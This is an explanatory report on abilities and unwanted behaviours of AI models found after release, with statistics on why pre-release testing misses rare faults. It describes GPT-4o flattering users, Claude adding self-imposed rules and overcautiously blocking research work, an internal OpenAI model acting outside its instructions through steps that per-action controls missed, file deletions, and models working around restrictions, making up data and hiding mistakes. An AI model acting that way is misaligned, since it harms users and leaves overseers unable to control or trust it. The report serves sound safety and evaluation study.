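Step-by-step reasoning is a good example of an ability that people found after a model's launch. In November 2021, Nye and colleagues showed that language models calculate more accurately if they write out their working. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was often enough. The last two papers came out 19 and 23 months after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API.

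Bowman gives a shorter delay of several months, counted from when OpenAI broadly deployed GPT-3. The difference depends partly on the starting date, because developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. He also cites a collection of unpublished reports by the writer Gwern Branwen, so some users may have noticed the ability well before researchers described it. Kojima and colleagues got their main results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had since trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may date from that training rather than from 2020.

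Even with these qualifications, this is probably the clearest case of an important ability that people found late. It is also hard to classify as either a fact that only use can reveal or one that a tester could have found in an afternoon, because the phrase takes a minute to try but the whole field took more than a year to think of it. More testers with more time might have found it sooner, but nobody at the time would have known to add a particular test for it to OpenAI's procedures.

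Hendrycks and colleagues report that users of an early image generator similarly discovered, after the release of a model that links pictures with text, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the images. Unreal Engine is software for making video games. The phrase probably steered the model towards polished, detailed pictures because pictures with this label in the training data tended to look that way. The model could have produced the better images from the start, but users first had to find wording that worked.

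### Mathematical problems

The best-documented recent cases come from mathematics, where other people can check whether an answer is right. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a website tracks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and on 4 January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for a tightened version of problem 728. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao, a mathematician, judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. Proofs for problems 729 and 397 soon followed. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reports that a second AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof for problem 397 into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

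GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026. About six weeks later, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, posted a solution that GPT-5.4 Pro had produced from a single prompt. The problem, about 60 years old, concerned sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had defined a score for such sets and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who had proved a related conjecture in 2022, had got stuck trying to prove this one. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the model used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Tao said that the people who had studied the problem had all made a slight wrong turn at the first move.

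Price used none of the more elaborate elicitation methods. He had been giving Erdős problems to the model to see what would happen, and didn't know the history of this one. But he couldn't have established the result alone. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as quite poor and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant, so a developer's own testers might have discarded the same output.

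OpenAI had some idea that its models could do mathematics, but nobody knew how far the ability went. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem*, a database of attempts puts the success rate at one or two percent, with most successes on the easier problems. At that rate, a tester who tried 20 problems would most likely see only failures. Tao warned that people publicise successes and seldom report failures, which can easily give outsiders the wrong impression of how capable the models are.

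Some claimed discoveries have been mistaken. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had "found" solutions to Erdős problems. It had found them by searching published papers and had not produced new proofs. A problem can stay on a list of open questions because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution. Searching thousands of obscure papers is a useful ability, but not the one people thought they had discovered. Since then, mathematicians have looked more carefully for earlier proofs. Tao found that a later proof by GPT-5.2 Pro was "rather different" from existing proofs, though the existing proofs may still have influenced it.

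### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides a cleaner measurement because ARC Prize tested the same model in two ways on the same day. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and scores higher for using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July 2026, scored 7.8%.

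OpenAI's researchers found this puzzling, since the same model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) came out 20 days after the model's release and explained the problem. The test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

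When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores and total costs on the semi-private games, which are not open to the public. "Reasoning effort" sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

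| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

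The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The higher scores also cost less to obtain.

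The parameters were identical, so the standard score of 62.7% was well below the limit of what Astra could do. Astra could work out the rules of a new game, but it often failed to carry what it had learnt over to the next turn.

However, this ability was not hidden from OpenAI. The company trains its models to work with retained reasoning, uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and had published their effect on Sol five weeks earlier. People who relied on the standard score were the ones at risk of underestimating Astra. The lower score is still valid for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a score near 100% is weak evidence of performance on less clearly defined work. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it had reached human-level general intelligence.

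Mixing the two harnesses also produces misleading comparisons. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did so itself. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticise the habit of rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Their criticism is fair when a company is advertising, but a tester who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should rerun tests this way, because a malicious user will also keep trying until something works.

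A third party got a similar jump from another company's model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and it scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's test. ARC Prize had time to test only one effort setting, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Four weeks later, the chip maker NVIDIA reported 100% with its own harness, which has a long-term memory and a supervisor program that redirects the model when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its harness. It used a different effort setting and ran only the 25 public games, which harness builders can study in advance. It also borrowed ideas from an earlier harness, VISTA, which had already completed every public level with Opus 5. So within a month of the model's release, at least two outside groups had got far more out of it than its launch score suggested.

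### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that it had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that people would discover it together over the following years. Nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuse either. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities.

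OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) later gave "capability overhang" a different meaning, the gap between what AI tools can do and what the typical user does with them. OpenAI estimated this gap by counting the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT produces for each customer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among people who used the company's business product every month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

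These numbers cannot measure an overhang in Clark's sense, because they compare some users with others, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't capture the most its tools can do. They aren't a very good measure of an overhang in OpenAI's sense either. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that someone who has never used data analysis may have no data to analyse, and that using more reasoning tokens doesn't prove that anyone has become more productive. It adds that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary if people used its products more.

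The two meanings lead to opposite advice. If nobody knows what a model can do, there is a case for more testing and a slower release. If the developer knows and the customers don't, the obvious remedy is training courses and wider access. A reader who takes OpenAI's figures as evidence about unknown abilities, or Clark's warning as a complaint about slow adoption, will draw the wrong conclusion.

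A wide gap in OpenAI's sense could keep a gap in Clark's sense open for longer. OpenAI says in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that it was shocked by the uses people found for ChatGPT, and that finding new uses takes a community of people exploring the tools. If most customers ask only simple questions, relatively few people are doing that exploring. Price and Barreto began their work on Erdős problems with a free version of ChatGPT, and somebody later gave them subscriptions to the most expensive version.

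### Has the hidden part shrunk?

Some researchers think the overhang in Clark's sense has shrunk since GPT-4, or at least hasn't grown, mainly because developers now do much of the eliciting themselves. In 2022 users had to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Since late 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the resulting models reason at length without a special prompt. On programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, this training should already have brought out most of the abilities that are easy to elicit. Models may still perform below their potential on messier work that is hard to grade, but a cautious tester can plan as if a model could do as well there as it does on programming.

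Others think the overhang is growing, or that people consistently underestimate it. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. In three years, researchers will surely know better ways to use today's models, just as they now know more about GPT-3 than they did in 2020. The fact that nobody can name the missing abilities today is weak evidence that there are none, because nobody could have named step-by-step reasoning in 2020. If this view is right, a safety rule triggered when a test detects a dangerous ability will take effect too late.

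The two sides are partly talking about different things. Goemans and colleagues distinguish basic additions to a model, such as simple tools and standard prompts, from elaborate systems with many steps and wide access to tools. As models improve, basic additions help less and less because developers build them in, while elaborate systems can help more when the underlying model is strong. So the kind of overhang that a single sentence could reveal in 2022 has probably shrunk, but the kind that takes weeks of engineering or thousands of attempts to reveal may well have grown.

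The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view. NVIDIA had Opus 5 completing every public game about two weeks before Astra came out. Astra then reached almost the same score on the semi-private games with a much simpler harness. So part of what looked like a new ability in September was already available in August to a team willing to build the software. The comparison is imperfect, since the sets of games differ and NVIDIA could study the public ones. Better use of an old model doesn't always match a new one. With the same two settings that Astra had, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games.

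A more direct test would be to give a model from 2025 the best harnesses and prompts of late 2026 and see how close it comes to the current frontier. If it came close on many kinds of work, the models of 2025 must have had a large overhang at launch. GPT-5 would be a good candidate until OpenAI shuts it down in December.

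## Which unwanted behaviours were noticed only once a model was in use?

People often notice unwanted behaviour sooner than a hidden ability, because users can run into it without looking for it. In the best-documented cases, it was noticed anywhere from a few days to more than two and a half years after release. How strongly each case supports the critics depends on what the developer had checked and what it already knew.

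### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft called the launch a limited preview, but people in more than 169 countries took part, so it was closer to a public release than to a trial with chosen partners.

Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it mixed up questions and sometimes answered in a threatening tone, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Fortune (2023) listed other mistakes, such as wrong answers about the current year and faulty financial calculations. GeekWire reported that on 16 February Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described a conversation with the chatbot that unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

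Microsoft had responded the evening before, eight days after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge*. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. It attributed this to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model's tendency to match the user's tone. Both explanations fit how language models work, since a hostile exchange earlier in the text makes another hostile reply more likely.

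Microsoft expected most people never to see this, because it took a lot of prompting. When users rated Bing's answers, 71% of the ratings were positive, but rare conversations that go badly wrong would barely affect that figure.

Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It had seen trouble begin at 15 turns. The limit was quick to apply and needed no new training, but it only prevented long conversations, and the model may have kept the same tendency.

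Microsoft's post doesn't describe its testing before launch, so it is hard to say how avoidable the problem was. A chat of 15 questions takes perhaps half an hour, and any tester who held a few provocative chats of that length would probably have seen something odd. But Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using a search engine for "social entertainment", and some users chatted with Bing for two hours. Testers who thought of Bing as a search tool would have had little reason to do that.

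### The strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

A very different fault was found at almost the same time in GPT-3, which developers had been using since June 2020. GPT-3 breaks text into tokens from a fixed list of 50,257. It represents each token with its own long series of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Tokens with related meanings usually lie close together.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), researchers on the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, were grouping tokens by their position in the embedding spaces of GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose weights anyone can download. When they looked up the token nearest each group's centre to see what the group was about, the same few peculiar strings kept turning up. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", and others looked like usernames or scraps of computer code. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average position of all tokens. The researchers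 had first guessed, wrongly, that they were the closest to the space's zero point.

Researchers asked ChatGPT about a set of strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", after a web search explained little. ChatGPT treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". The researchers then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat the strings back, using twelve wordings of the request. Its replies included claims that it had not heard, unrelated words, spelled-out nonsense and insults such as "You're a jerk." Some strings produced different answers on different tries, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, which should produce the same answer every time.

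Next they searched the list systematically, putting each of the 50,257 tokens into a request and discarding those that GPT-3 repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in batches of 50, and 374 still caused problems. About 240 of those were harmless fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", and the other 130 or so were truly strange.

The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build the token list but nearly absent from the text it used to train the models. The models therefore had a token for each string but had learnt almost nothing about it.

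*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, dates the work to January 2023, 31 months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which uses the same token list, had by then been public for almost four years. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the older GPT-3 model still showed the unwanted behaviour.

This is the longest delay among these cases, but it is not strong evidence that important facts emerge only in use. The fault did little harm, because hardly anybody types such strings, and finding it did not require users. OpenAI could have sent GPT-3 all 50,257 requests before launch at small cost, but had no reason to think of doing so. Two people discovered the fault while studying something else, and they needed a model whose internals they could inspect.

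The case better supports another part of the critics' argument, because developers built on a flaw for years without knowing it was there. OpenAI reused GPT-2's token list for GPT-3, so GPT-3 had the same fault, and ChatGPT mishandled many of the same strings.

### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI missed an unwanted behaviour in an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT mostly used in early 2025. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Users soon shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. One person on Reddit described how it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

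By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it tried to reduce it by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This behaviour is called sycophancy. OpenAI's definition covers flattery as well as validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. A model that does this to someone in a mental health crisis could seriously harm them.

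**How training produced it.** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer based on a combination of signals. These signals can include correctness, helpfulness, safety, how well people like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the resulting model behaves.

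The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment.

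**What the checks found.** OpenAI put the finished update through several kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learnt about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| User trial (an A/B test, which gives some users the new version) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
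| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful, and fits the Model Spec | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, or worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No part of the launch process tracked sycophancy |

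OpenAI had good numbers, but some experts were vaguely uneasy. It launched because the users in the trial had responded well, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. The new reward signal trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, and the trial judged the model partly by thumbs-ups. A model that has learnt to please people will do well in such a trial, whether it pleases them by being right or by flattering them. The trial also recorded what people liked at the time, while the harm from bad advice may come weeks later. Only the experts judged the model by a different standard, which is a reason to give their doubts more weight than their number would suggest.

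Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these models closely, comments on the review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He thinks the biggest mistake was the same decision, to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently only just begun to train on ratings it had been collecting for a couple of years.

In OpenAI's defence, expert testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. Hindsight also makes it easier to see which doubts mattered. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had not turned that work into a test that an update must pass,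 such as asking the model to assess a set of bad plans and counting how often it approved.

So the episode is mostly evidence of a gap in OpenAI's procedures, and only partly of something that could be learnt from use. OpenAI says one thing it learnt from use was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. But people had been using earlier versions that way for months before the update, so the company could have learnt this without releasing a sycophantic model.

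OpenAI's staff expected the April update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The company later promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including sycophancy, false statements and deception, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let some volunteers try new versions earlier.

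Correcting a model's tone can make it worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported from the accompanying safety document that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, and the score on OpenAI's main health test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop probably too large to be chance.

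OpenAI published these results with the update, so customers did not have to discover the new errors themselves. But it did not compare how much the two versions flatter people, as the specialist site Mixed pointed out. Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word that the update reduced flattery.

### A model used only inside OpenAI

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had acted outside its instructions during a limited deployment. Only the company's own staff were using the model at the time, so this was not a failure after launch.

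OpenAI's existing tests missed the behaviour partly because many were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, so they rarely had the chance to misbehave in this way, but the new model kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and a brief test cannot reveal a fault that develops over hours. The controls had a similar weakness because they checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

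OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It then trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, which reduced the problem. OpenAI also added a monitor that can pause a session until the user has looked at what the model is doing, and gave staff more ways to inspect the model's work.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious breach in the first several weeks after access resumed.

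This is encouraging, but the evidence that the repair worked is thin. OpenAI gave no figures for the rerun and judged the severity itself. The model doesn't behave identically each time, so the better result may be partly due to chance. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often, so its later record may differ from that of the first few weeks.

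OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. But it doesn't support the claim that a company must release a model to the public to learn such things, because a limited group of employees was enough. Staff might also have found the problems with Bing and GPT-4o if enough of them had held long, personal conversations with these systems, although a company's engineers may not be very similar to its customers.

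### Reports since the summer of 2026

More recent cases are harder to judge because the evidence is mostly users' posts. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 9 July 2026, and by 13 July several people had complained that it had deleted their files without asking. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, lost most of the files on his computer, and another developer said he had lost a company database. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (Indian Express, 2026) cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Giving any model unrestricted access to a whole computer without backups is risky. The reports establish that some users lost data within days of the launch, but not how often this happened or whether Sol was worse than its predecessors.

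The most disputed case of the autumn involves Anthropic's Claude. On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, who describes himself as a former contract engineer at Anthropic, claimed that Claude models try to "sabotage" machine learning research at every stage. He was so frustrated that he had built a tool to pass such work to other companies' models. Pearl (2026) reports similar complaints from other users in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*.

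When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it included safeguards that made the model less useful for some AI research, and it did not tell users when they were active. Anthropic had added them deliberately and described them in the technical document that came with the model, though few customers read such documents. It dropped the hidden safeguards within about two days, after researchers objected.

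Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company was currently weakening Claude's answers on AI research as Claude generated them, but acknowledged that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), had already disclosed this. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving the design of language models.

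Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. For now, it advises users to have Claude review its self-imposed rules and delete those it no longer needs. The company is working on a fix for later models but has given no date.

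Schirano mentioned that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when he confronted it, but Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. A language model can apologise for almost anything a user accuses it of, so the admission doesn't help identify the cause. A better test would be to give Claude and other models the same research tasks, without mentioning sabotage, and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Until someone runs that test, overcaution is the more plausible explanation, although it comes from the company under suspicion.

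If Anthropic is right, the case resembles GPT-3's strange strings in that the same fault appeared in more than one model before the public heard of it. But Anthropic's staff may have known about the fault for some time, in which case the delay would be more in disclosing it than in discovering it.

Some complaints that arrive with a new model concern faults that people found before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, people who had tried it before the launch complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers. OpenAI thinks that some of them missed improvements it made at the last minute. If so, outsiders had little time with the version that customers received.

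### How long discovery took

The table shows the time from a model becoming available to somebody noticing the behaviour or, if that date is unknown, publicly reporting it. It leaves out OpenAI's internal model because it had no public launch and the company gave no starting date.

| Behaviour | Available from | Noticed or reported | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 2 to 3 days | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring |
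| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files (cause not established) | 9 July 2026 | By 13 July 2026 | Up to 4 days | Users |
| Bing turns hostile in long chats | 7 February 2023 | By 15 February 2023 | Up to 8 days | Users and journalists |
| Claude is overcautious in long tasks (Anthropic's explanation) | 9 November 2026 for Fable 5.2; 22 September for Opus 5.5 | 24 November 2026 | 15 days for Fable 5.2; 63 for Opus 5.5 | Users, and Anthropic's staff at an unknown date |
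| GPT-3 cannot repeat certain strings | June 2020 | January 2023 | 31 months | Two independent researchers |

The table includes only unwanted behaviours that became known, and the reasons they became known also affect how long they took to find. It therefore doesn't show that people usually find such behaviour within a couple of weeks, well before the next model arrives.

Nobody keeps a complete register of such discoveries, and much depends on what developers choose to publish. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reported that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models. Some models had looked for ways around restrictions, made up data or concealed their own mistakes. The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*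 quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and too infrequent. OpenAI also pointed out that the industry has no common standard for reporting such behaviour. It now plans to lean towards publishing cases even when their importance is unclear. If it does, the number of known cases will rise even if its models behave no worse.

Behaviours that the public discovers quickly are also easier to hear about. A single screenshot can show a chatbot's threat, and hundreds of millions of people may be in a position to take one. But if a model gave slightly worse advice to people who write in poor English, no single user would see anything strange, and somebody would have to compare thousands of conversations to find the problem. Such behaviour would take longer to discover and would get less attention afterwards, so a list drawn from news reports will contain too little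 of it.

The same bias makes it impossible to work out how common such failures are. These five cases span more than three years, and Segreto counted 24 flagship releases in 2025 alone. Most releases may have had no serious hidden fault, or one that never became news.

This section cannot include behaviour that nobody has noticed yet, and people have had little time to find faults in recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for less than two weeks at the end of November 2026, so any fault known by then had been found within that time. If GPT-5 had a fault that took as long to find as GPT-3's strange strings, it would not be found until March 2028. OpenAI will have retired GPT-5 by then, so outsiders could find the fault only if a later model had inherited it.

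## Why does testing before release miss so much?

Before release, a developer may test a model on thousands of inputs, or occasionally millions. Users then send it billions. This difference would lead to many discoveries after release even if testers designed every test well and judged every answer correctly.

### What a clean test result proves

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that one conversation doesn't show it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n independent conversations shows it is (1 − p)^n. If n tests show nothing, p is probably small. To estimate how small, testers usually find the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

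If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 test conversations, testers can conclude only that it probably occurs in fewer than 3 out of 10,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in those tests, but will occur about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same calculation. They had models answer about 100,000 prompts, so a behaviour would need a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

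The rarer a failure is, the more tests it takes to rule out. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a near-perfect benchmark score can hide the difference between a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 99.999% of the time. The first fails a hundred times as often. To show with 95% confidence that a model reaches the higher standard, a tester would need to run about 300,000 tests without a failure.

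### Why discoveries keep arriving

A behaviour with rate p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of appearing at least once in n conversations. The number of behaviours that people should expect to find is the sum of these chances over everything the model might do:

expected discoveries after n conversations = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The table gives an example with invented numbers. A model has 70 unwanted behaviours, ten occurring at each of seven rates. The developer runs 100,000 tests, and after launch people hold ten million conversations with the model each day.

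| Rate of the behaviour | Found in 100,000 tests | Found after 1 day of use | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
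| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Total, out of 70 | about 27 | about 47 | about 57 | about 66 |

The first day of use adds about 20 discoveries, the next nine days add 10, and the following 90 days add 9. Discoveries slow down but continue for months, because each tenfold increase in conversations makes it feasible to find the behaviours in another row of the table. Testing follows the same pattern. A developer that ran a million tests would find about 37 of the behaviours before launch, 10 fewer than the public would find in a day.

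These totals depend on the invented mix of fault rates. Nobody knows the real mix, and if nearly all of a model's faults were common, testing would catch nearly all of them. But the general point does not depend on the mix. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) argues that at the current scale of use, events that testers have almost no chance of observing will occur regularly in public.

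In this illustration, the behaviours discovered late are also the rarest. A fault that occurs once in a billion conversations matters only if a single occurrence can do serious harm. Working instructions for a biological weapon would matter at that rate, but a rude answer would not.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that tests resemble real use, and that somebody notices every occurrence.

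Tests are often not independent. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each collects 100,000 answers, but if a fault depends on the prompt, they count as only 1,000 trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. Real conversations also cluster, for example when thousands of people try the same prompt after seeing it online, so ten million conversations may reveal fewer faults than the formula predicts.

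Running each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round the safeguards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Sampling more answers also changed which models looked safer.

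Another model judged these answers, and there were so many that even a tiny error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would eventually flag at least one answer for about 63% of safe requests. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's result.

Tests that don't resemble real use can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Testers who choose prompts likely to cause trouble may find a one-in-a-million behaviour in a few hundred attempts. If they leave out a whole kind of use, they won't find the faults specific to it however many other tests they run, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to those faults.

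Faults take longer to discover when people don't notice or report every occurrence. If people notice and report only one occurrence in 100, they would discover about 27 faults in the illustration after one day instead of 47, and 47 after 100 days instead of 66. Many faults would then be discovered months or years after release.

The formula also treats each rate as fixed. But when someone publishes a way around a safeguard, others can copy it, and a failure that was very rare can soon become common.

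### Forecasting what testers have not seen

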